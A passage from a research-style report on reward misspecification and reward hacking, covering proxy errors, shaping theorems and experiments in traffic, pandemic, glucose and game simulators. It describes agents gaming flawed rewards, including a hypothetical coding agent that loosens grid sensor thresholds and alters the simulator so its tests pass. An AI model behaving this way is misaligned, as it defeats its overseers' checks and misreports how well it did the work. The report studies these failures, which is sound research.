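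Studies that tracked real viewers reached different conclusions. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined surveys with browsing data from 1,181 people. A small group with high prior levels of gender and racial resentment accounted for most viewing of extremist channels, and many of them already subscribed to those channels. A biased algorithm should make radical videos more frequent towards the end of a session, but the Computational Social Science Lab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* found that they became less frequent. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, which used automated accounts, found only a tiny drift towards the extremes. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for accounts on the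 far left and from +0.77 to +0.79 for those on the far right.

Liu and colleagues tested whether slanted video recommendations change political opinions. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the main design, some people chose from balanced recommendations, while others chose from lists in which three of every four videos shared the slant of the last one watched. The slanted lists changed what people watched but had no detectable short-term effect on their political attitudes.

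None of this clears YouTube completely. In Dartmouth's account of his study, Nyhan objected that the platform still hosts extremist videos for free and channels them to subscribers. Liu and colleagues can't rule out effects from years of exposure or on small vulnerable groups. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so the version critics first attacked may have been worse. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues sent bots with no viewing history through more than 12,000 sessions in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Far-left and far-right figures were disproportionately visible among the political figures YouTube recommended, and the bots had no past preferences that could explain this. The study measured what YouTube displayed, not its effect on viewers.

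The example therefore supports the argument about measurement better than the claim about radicalisation, because watch time can be a poor measure of well-being even if optimising for it radicalises nobody.

### How measured goals crowd out unmeasured ones

When a reward combines goals that a machine records well with goals it records badly, the well-recorded goals get more weight than anyone intended. The delivery robot's proxy deducts 1 point from the rushed policy where the true reward deducts 20, because the bumper switch registers only one contact for every twenty pedestrians forced aside. Time and electricity still count in full, because a clock and a meter record every minute and every cent.

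One remedy is to raise the penalty from 20 to 400 points per contact. The rushed policy then scores −43, as it does under the true reward, and the brisk policy (−25) comes first, as it should. But suppose that training finds a fourth policy, in which the robot heads straight for people and swerves at the last moment. It takes 16 minutes, uses €0.80 of electricity and forces one pedestrian aside, without touching anyone. Its true return is −44, the worst of the four, yet its proxy return is −24, the best of the four, and no penalty on contacts can lower it. A larger weight can make up for events that a sensor misses at random. It can't make up for behaviour that does the harm without triggering the sensor, and optimisation will tend to find such behaviour because it scores well. (Economists study a similar tilt in employees' pay under the name of multitask incentive theory, which the section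 on economics covers.)

### Rewards that are easier to learn from

Now suppose that success is easy to measure. The robot gets 10 points for delivering its parcel and nothing for anything else, and its route has ten junctions with two exits each. A robot that chooses exits at random will deliver the parcel on average once in 1,024 trips. Every other trip earns zero, which gives the learning algorithm no information about which turns were right. A small reward for each correct turn would provide that information from the first trip.

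Adding rewards for intermediate behaviour is called reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes sparse and delayed rewards as central obstacles to efficient learning, and designers have long used shaping to get around them. But shaping can go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent steering a bicycle for moving closer to its destination. The agent learned to circle the destination indefinitely instead of reaching it.

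In a simple example, a delivery robot's map has only a depot, a bridge and a customer, in that order. Delivering the parcel earns 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Driving straight to the customer takes two steps, so the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The designers then add a bonus of 3 whenever the robot moves from the depot to the bridge. Driving straight now has a return of 3 + 9 = 12. Shuttling between the depot and the bridge forever earns the bonus every second step, for a return of 3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8. Under the new reward, the best policy therefore never delivers the parcel.

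A bonus of 2 would have been harmless, since shuttling would earn 10.5 and driving straight 11. But if somebody raises γ to 0.99, perhaps to make the robot take better account of battery wear, shuttling earns about 100 and driving straight only 11.9. The safe size of a bonus depends on settings that designers may change for unrelated reasons.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. For a step from state s to state s′ they add

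F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses that gain when it leaves. In the example, if the potential is 3.33 at the bridge and 0 at the depot and the customer, the first step to the bridge still earns a bonus of 0.9 × 3.33 = 3. Going back to the depot loses 3.33, or 3 after one step of discounting, so a round trip earns nothing. Driving straight to the customer earns 3 + 0.9 × (10 − 3.33) = 9, the same as its original return.

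The same cancellation happens on any route. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), which attributes potential shaping to Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper, notes that the starting state does not depend on the policy. The term for the last state vanishes in an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. For runs that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the condition that the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise the robot might profit by ending its run in a car park with a high potential.

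What remains is the same constant for every policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states this as a lemma:

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The shaped reward therefore ranks all policies, including imperfect ones, in the same order as the original reward, so it is not misspecified relative to the original. Other forms of shaping are safe only if the designers make assumptions about the environment. The bonus of 2 was safe only because the designers knew the distances, the delivery reward and γ.

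This guarantee covers the ranking but not the speed of learning, which depends on the potential the designers choose. Choosing a good potential requires a fair idea of how promising each state is, and a designer who knew that precisely would have little need to train the agent. Bahrpeyma also stresses that the classical result assumes a fixed potential, while many current systems change their guidance during training.

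### Treating means as ends

In a 1998 textbook, Sutton and Barto warned against using rewards to tell an agent how to achieve its task, since it might collect the rewards for subgoals without achieving the real goal. Marklund and colleagues show that this can happen in an example with only three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 and can move on only with a small probability ε per step. It then reaches a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay indefinitely or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

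Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average, which is the best possible. An agent that stays on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible. Suppose the proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of +5 and leaves the other rewards unchanged. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while always moving on earns only about 1.03, because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. The policy that maximises the proxy is therefore the worst policy under the true reward. The same would happen with any proxy reward for the stepping stone above about 1, which is a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

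Marklund and colleagues define the error generally. The value V of a state is the reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards, relative to its long-run average. A proxy conflates reward with value to degree β if it equals (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, up to scale and an added constant. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the proxy's best policy the worst one under the true reward.

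Using V as the potential in potential-based shaping would be harmless, because the agent would gain the value of the stepping stone once and lose it on leaving. The problem arises when the agent receives that value again at every step.

Hand-designed rewards can contain this mistake, and learned rewards may too. People often choose between two clips of behaviour by judging where each seems to be heading, but the standard learning method assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. If it earns reward for every short abstention, it may earn more by prompting one-minute abstentions forever than by curing the patient,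 since a cured patient stops coming.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to the rewarding states but can easily stay in promising ones. They leave a general proof to future work, and concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real reward functions exactly.

### When a wrong reward helps

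Departing from the true reward can also make training more effective. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which train a language model by making answers with above-average rewards more likely. In the paper's simplified model, training boosts an answer at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Training can therefore boost a common answer faster than a better but rarer one.

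One simulation by Shang and colleagues gives the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. If the model initially produces the best answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, the average reward is about −0.82, and training boosts the mediocre answer about 90 times as strongly as the best one. Once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the training signal nearly disappears and progress stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If a proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 as well, training goes directly to the best one.

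That proxy is misspecified, because it gives a mediocre answer the same reward as bad ones, but it produces a good policy sooner than the true reward would. The proof covers a single question, a simple type of model and exact gradients, so it does not establish how often such errors help in practice. A designer would also need to know which answers are mediocre to use such a proxy deliberately.

An experiment with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, suggests that partial credit doesn't always make learning easier. The model's answers had to meet two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the answer met both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When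 the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work well. Neither reward is a safe default, because in some other cases partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Misweighting, ontological error and scope error

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified proxies into three types, which they illustrate with road traffic.

| Type | What is wrong with the proxy | Example from road traffic |
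|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It contains the right goals with the wrong relative importance | The true reward counts journey time and acceleration (a source of carbon emissions), and the proxy gives acceleration too little weight |
| Ontological error | It captures a concept by a different quantity, or leaves a goal out | The proxy measures congestion by average speed instead of average journey time |
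| Scope error | It measures over only part of the relevant time, space or population | A city monitors only its highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets |

Average speed can rise even as the average journey takes longer, although the two seem to measure the same thing. If two cars each travel 60 kilometres at 60 km/h, the average journey takes one hour. If one drives at 120 km/h and the other at 20 km/h, the average speed rises to 70 km/h, but the average journey takes an hour and three quarters. This is because the faster car saves only half an hour, while the slower one takes two hours longer.

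The three types of error do not correspond neatly to the two motives for using a proxy. Scope errors usually come from the cost of measurement, as with the highways. Ontological errors can come from either motive, since a designer may substitute a quantity that is easier to record or add one that is easier to learn from. Misweighting needs neither motive, because a designer who can measure every goal perfectly may still weight them badly. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies, whose results the next section reports. Four are misweightings, four are ontological errors and one is a scope error, so nearly half of their test cases would arise even if designers never replaced a goal with something more convenient.

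The types also overlap. Leaving a goal out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The robot's bumper switch is an ontological error, but for the rushed policy it has the same effect as dividing the weight on pedestrians by 20. The labels are still useful because they suggest different repairs: new weights for misweighting, wider monitoring for a scope error, and a different measure for an ontological error, though such a measure may not exist.

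### Does conflict cause misspecification?

Reward functions can be misspecified even when a task's goals don't conflict. Pan and colleagues say that misspecification occurs because tasks have numerous, often conflicting goals, which is false if they mean that conflict is necessary. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players aim to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. Although it caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and it never needed to finish the course.

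*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward. But OpenAI says the researchers adopted the game's existing score, which is closer to the measurement motive. Either way, finishing quickly and finishing ahead do not conflict. The paper also gives a simpler case, in which a robot arm had to place a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent turned the block upside down.

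A clean win would have satisfied both the wish to win and the wish that the boat not catch fire, so the designers did not fail by balancing these goals badly. A defender of the causal claim might still count the wish to avoid fire as a conflicting goal, but if every unstated wish counts as one, the claim cannot be wrong and explains nothing.

The true reward is harder to write down when there are many goals, and harder still when they conflict. If a designer has ten goals and a 90% chance of measuring each one adequately, and the chances are independent, the chance of measuring all of them adequately is only 35%. When the goals conflict, the designer also has to choose how much weight to give each one. These weights hardly matter when one policy is best on every goal.

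An error also does more harm when goals conflict. On the quarter-circle front in the previous section, giving one of two equally important goals twice its proper weight reduced the true return by about 5%. Leaving the other goal out moves the best point to (10, 0) and lowers the true return from 14.1 to 10, a loss of 29%. If the two goals had risen and fallen together, leaving one out would not have reduced the true return.

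Pan and colleagues report a similar case in Riverraid, a video game in which a plane flies along a river. The true reward was the game's score, which normally comes from destroying enemies, but they rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Although the proxy discouraged shooting, larger models survived longer and also scored more, because the game awards points for passing checkpoints. The proxy did not always match the true reward, because some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without going anywhere.

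The stationary plane and the circling boat each used time on the proxy that they needed for the real task, even though neither task had conflicting goals. An error in the proxy becomes harmful when the behaviour it rewards competes with what people want. In a single-goal task, whether the two compete depends on the details of the environment. With conflicting goals, they compete whenever the proxy neglects one goal and the agent has reached the Pareto front, because any further gain on the other goals must then make the neglected one worse. Before the agent reaches the front, all the goals can still improve together, so a neglected goal may look safe early in training.

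## What optimising a flawed reward does: theorems and experiments

Performance on a goal that the proxy neglects may improve early in training and decline later. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this pattern mathematically and proves the conditions under which the later harm is certain.

### Leaving out an attribute

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes. People's utility U, which serves as the true reward, rises with every attribute. A constraint function C represents limited resources. It also rises with every attribute and may not exceed zero, so once the resources run out, one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The designers can't list everything people care about, so their proxy depends on fewer than L attributes. A robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through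 feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which might describe a chronological feed with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows what happens as the system raises revenue and engagement quality equally and wastes no resources.

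| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small loss of diversity brings a gain in revenue about seven times as large. By the third row this rate has reversed, and the last 0.14-point gain in the proxy lowers utility by 1.9 points. The early gains depend on where the system starts. If it started at (5, 5, 5, 5), utility would fall from the first step.

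Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers any strictly increasing proxy that omits an attribute. If the state of the world settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

The overall outcome can improve even when one attribute falls to its lowest value. If the recommender's proxy contained three of the four attributes, each of the three would end at 5.77, for a total of 17.3. That is higher than the starting total of 16, even though the fourth attribute would be at zero.

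The second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation is certain to do harm. The main condition is that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Under that condition, for any level of utility, however low, and any omitted attribute, optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or below it, provided the attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever algorithm the robot uses. Without compactness the guarantee fails, because a robot could fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

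Two small examples show what compactness excludes. Let x + y be at most 10, with no lower limit on x or y, so that the feasible set is unbounded, and let the proxy be x alone. If utility is x + y, a robot that wastes nothing can trade y for x forever while utility stays at 10. This is the straight front from the earlier section, extended without end. If utility is instead −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, each extra point of an attribute adds less than the last, and the same trade lowers utility from about −0.01 at (5, 5) to about −1 at (10, 0), −148 at (15, −5) and −22,000 at (20, −10). If y could not fall below zero, utility would fall no further than about −1.

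Diminishing returns of this kind are common, and each further gain in one thing often takes more resources than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that either condition can be enough for compactness, given some technical assumptions. Their result supports the last step of the argument under conditions that many real tasks roughly meet. But it assumes the first step, since the constraint forces every attribute to compete with every other. It also doesn't cover proxies that give attributes the wrong weights. A recommender whose proxy contained all four attributes, with double weight on revenue and engagement quality, would end with a utility of 19.0, close to the maximum of 20.

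### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues dropped the assumption about resources and asked when a proxy is safe to optimise in any environment. They call two reward functions unhackable relative to a set of policies if the functions never rank two of those policies in opposite orders. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally even when the true reward ranks one above the other.

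Their cleaning robot example shows how delicate this is. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1 point, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, while the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy then never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner values more, though it ties some sets that the owner values differently. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the owner values cleaning it alone more than cleaning the other two rooms (3 against 2.5), but the proxy scores it lower (1 against 2).

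Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot cleans each room either always or never. The proxy in the report's first section gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, while the owner values all three equally. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, earns 1 point a day on both the proxy and the true reward. Another that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher even though the second earns more true reward, so leaving out the kitchen is no longer harmless once the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room.

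Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The proof is short if a policy may toss a coin at the start of a run to decide how to act throughout it. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Then one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Let M(p) be the policy that follows the best one with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, the return of M(p) rises steadily under both functions. Any other policy π has the same return as M(α) under the first function and M(β) under the second, for some α and β. If α were 0.3 and β were 0.7, M(0.5) would have a higher return than π under the first function and a lower one under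 the second, which contradicts unhackability. So α equals β for every policy, and both functions rank all policies by this number.

A geometric argument extends the result to policies that choose afresh at each step. The result also holds for only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite set of policies, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant.

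A reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is therefore hackable relative to everything its owner cares about. A policy that neglects the dishes and solves climate change would be enough to make it hackable, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find one in training. Skalse and colleagues make this point and call their definition "arguably too strict". The definition also counts a tiny disagreement as much as a ruinous one. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show how often training finds the bad policies or how bad they are.

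### Correlation under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* gives a looser definition. It starts from a base policy, which is an existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes functions that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

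The definition sets a clear threshold, since designers whose trained system does worse than the base policy should have kept the base policy. But it misses some losses. If the base policy in the recommender example is the starting feed, utility can fall from 20 back to 16, erasing everything gained in training, before the decline counts as hacking. An engineer might reasonably want a term for that loss too.

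A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward gives little protection because it depends mainly on common behaviour. Suppose that nearly half of the base policy's steps earn 1 point on both, and nearly half earn 0 on both. One step in a thousand uses a loophole that earns 2 on the proxy and −10 on the true reward, yet the correlation is still about 0.78. An agent that learns to use the loophole at every step earns twice the proxy reward of an agent that always takes good steps, but its true reward is −10 per step. If the base policy never used the loophole, the correlation would be perfect no matter how harmful the loophole was.

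### How much information a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies the extreme case of this process, in which an agent fully understands its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The paper mainly examines how much information about people's preferences such a proxy must contain to be safe.

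The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an untrained robot that knows nothing about its environment or its owner's wishes. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the best expected value that such an uninformed policy can achieve. The second baseline is a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function. This robot is far more dangerous because it has the skill to rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose, and the paper assumes that the resulting value is much lower than V₀ and close to zero. Performance is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† between these two values.

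The first theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

For each outcome, consider the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Here p is the highest of these chances. D measures how far the threshold lies above what a random objective would achieve, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Formally, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses, one with probability V† of heads and the other with probability equal to the mean value under a random objective plus half a standard deviation. Specifying a safe outcome in the proxy takes about D bits. That outcome will probably be unattainable, so the proxy also needs a long list of safe alternatives, roughly 1/p of them.

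If V† is 0.5 and the figure for random objectives is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits. That is only about 500 megabytes, but a person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so collecting that much information would take at least 4 billion choices. The paper suggests much larger amounts. For an agent that maintains a company's software, it supposes that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. Nobody has measured either number. Describing an outcome completely also takes more information than identifying a safe one, unless safe outcomes are extremely rare.

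The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is terrible would reveal nothing about a blackout that begins a minute later. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups, and p becomes the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. The paper argues that p may still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if a group is so broad that a capable agent can nearly always reach part of it, 1/p is close to 1 and the minimum shrinks to about D. How alarming the result is therefore depends on how well preferences generalise, which the theorems take as given.

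In the paper's power-grid example, a coding agent earns reward for keeping the number of outages low and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen when sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensors' thresholds. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Engineers could forbid either trick once they knew of it, but the paper argues there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

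In these theorems, the danger comes from the complexity of what people want, so a task could meet their conditions even if its goals did not conflict.

A third theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. Some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, does better than V₀ no matter how few bits the designers can convey, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. This matches the recommender example, where results improve before they get worse. The theorem shows that a safe amount of optimisation exists, but doesn't give designers a way to find it without access to the true reward.

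### Nine flawed proxies

All these results concern what could happen or must eventually happen. Pan and colleagues tested what happens in practice. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes their study as the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking. They used four simulators, covering road traffic, the response to COVID-19, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. For each one, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, then trained agents on the proxies and measured the results on the true reward.

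They wanted to know how the damage changes as agents become more capable. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table gives the outcome for each proxy.

| Simulator | Type of error | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
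| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Misweighting | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ontological | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
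| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The five harmful proxies were one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. This fits the recommender example, where leaving attributes out did much more damage than weighting them badly, but there are too few proxies to confirm the pattern. If misweightings and ontological errors were equally likely to be harmful, a split at least as uneven as one against three would still arise about half the time.

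In four cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. The proxy was the same at every size, so the larger networks could presumably represent or find a strategy that the smaller ones missed. An engineer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted the drop.

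The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy of moderate quality. They tested three detectors on five tasks. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

Other measures of capability gave less clear results. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues varied the length of training. The true reward was for surviving while moving smoothly, but the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. The table has "No" for this proxy, apparently because it reports the effect of network size. If longer training counts, six of the nine proxies did harm, including two of the four misweightings.

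The researchers gave the agent finer control over acceleration in the traffic simulator and better information in the COVID-19 simulator, by increasing the rate of random testing. The true reward fell in the traffic simulator and tended to fall slightly in the COVID-19 simulator, but the proxy reward stayed about the same in both, so the agents did not gain proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. More likely, many policies score about equally well on the proxy, and nothing in training favours the ones that people would want.

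### The highway merge

The clearest case came from the traffic proxy that replaces journey time with average speed. Cars on a slip road have to join a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can but slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars. It receives the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them.

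Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The average speed went up because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the slip road, no longer had to make room. But the average journey became much longer because the passengers in the autonomous cars were stuck.

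An invented example shows how average speed can improve while average journey time gets worse. Eighteen cars are on the highway and two are on the slip road, all with 10 kilometres to go. If the two cars merge, everyone drives at 50 km/h and arrives in 12 minutes. If they stop instead, the other eighteen drive at 60 km/h and arrive in 10 minutes, and the average speed rises to 54 km/h, counting the stopped cars as zero. If the two cars wait an hour and then drive at 60 km/h, the average journey takes 16 minutes. Any wait over 20 minutes makes the average journey longer than if they had merged. A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but every extra minute adds to its journey time.

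This case fits the argument about conflicting goals quite well, because drivers on the highway and passengers on the slip road compete for the same stretch of road, and the proxy favours the larger group. The designers could easily have measured journey times in the simulator, so their mistake was choosing the wrong quantity to reward.

The shooting penalty in Riverraid, described in the previous section, is the counterexample. That proxy differs a good deal from the game's score, but skilful flying raises both.

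### Hacking despite positive correlation

To check whether they had chosen bad proxies, Pan and colleagues took an agent from early in training and the same agent at its highest proxy reward, and ran each 30 times. They calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across the runs. It was usually positive and often strong, including in cases where reward hacking occurred. It was lower for the trained agents but still high.

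This can happen because a correlation across one agent's runs does not measure how the rewards differ between agents. Suppose that an early agent's three runs score 10, 11 and 12 on both the proxy and the true reward. After training, its runs score 15, 16 and 17 on the proxy and 5, 6 and 7 on the true reward. The correlation is perfect both before and after training, perhaps because light traffic raises both scores. Yet training has raised the proxy by 5 points and lowered the true reward by 5. An engineer who tested the proxy by checking this correlation would have found nothing wrong.

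The one exception was the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative. The paper's best-known example therefore does not illustrate its claim about positive correlation. However, *Correlated Proxies* found a clear positive correlation between the two rewards in the same simulator, where higher average speeds went with shorter journey times. It measured the correlation step by step under a model of human driving, and human drivers hardly ever stop for good on a slip road. Whether average speed is a reasonable proxy therefore depends on the driving behaviour used to measure the correlation.

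The size of these correlations is uncertain. With 30 runs, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

### Weighing the experiments

The experiments show that a plausible-looking proxy can lead a more capable agent to do worse, sometimes abruptly, but they can't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. Pan and colleagues built the errors into the proxies themselves, so the share of proxies that did harm depends on their choice of errors as well as on how the agents behaved. With milder or worse errors, they might have found that two of the nine proxies did harm, or all nine.

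The experiments also cannot test whether conflicting goals cause misspecification, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks in which an agent has to balance several goals and included no single-goal tasks for comparison. Their results concern what happens after someone has misspecified a reward. The claim that conflicting goals lead designers to make such mistakes comes from the paper's introduction, and none of the experiments studies designers.

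All four environments are also simulations. They build on serious models (the glucose simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration approved), but they leave out most of what people would do in response to the system's behaviour. In a real city, the passengers stuck on the slip road would complain, and someone would probably switch the system off within the hour. This omission matters less for harms that build up slowly or fall on people who have no way to complain.

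Pan and colleagues acknowledge that network size is also an imperfect measure of capability. Their three additional checks help, but each covers a single environment, and only the check on training time shows the proxy reward rising as the true reward falls.

### Later work on the same simulators

*Correlated Proxies* repeated the exercise in three of the simulators with a stricter test, comparing trained agents with a sensible base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

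| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy did worse than the base policy in every case, and in traffic the penalty was 25 times the base policy's. Agents trained on the true reward (last column) beat the base policy everywhere, so the agents were capable of the tasks and the proxies were at fault. When the researchers penalised agents for straying from the base policy, training on the same flawed proxies did better than the base policy in all three simulators, at least with the best-tuned penalty. This is roughly what one would expect from Goldilocks' Law.

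Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents against the worst reward function compatible with a given correlation with the proxy. They report better worst-case results than that penalty achieved.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that a proxy can lead to a very poor policy even when correcting the reward for a few transitions (steps from one state to the next) would restore the best one. They note that most known examples of reward hacking involve rewarding something too much, such as a checkpoint that a racing agent can pass repeatedly. Their method looks for over-rewarded transitions by comparing the trained agent's runs with those of a reference policy, and corrects the proxy where it has ranked a pair of runs wrongly.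 On the benchmarks from Pan and colleagues, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a formula based on the true reward supplied the comparisons, so the experiments did not test how well people would make them.

All of this work assumes that the simulators have a true reward, but later researchers have changed the original ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses two different true rewards for each of the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. *Correlated Proxies* swaps the roles in the glucose simulator, making the patient's health the true reward and a reward that favours cheap insulin the proxy. Protecting health at great expense is therefore reward hacking in the original experiment but would not be in the later one.

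## Healthcare: survival, risk and cost

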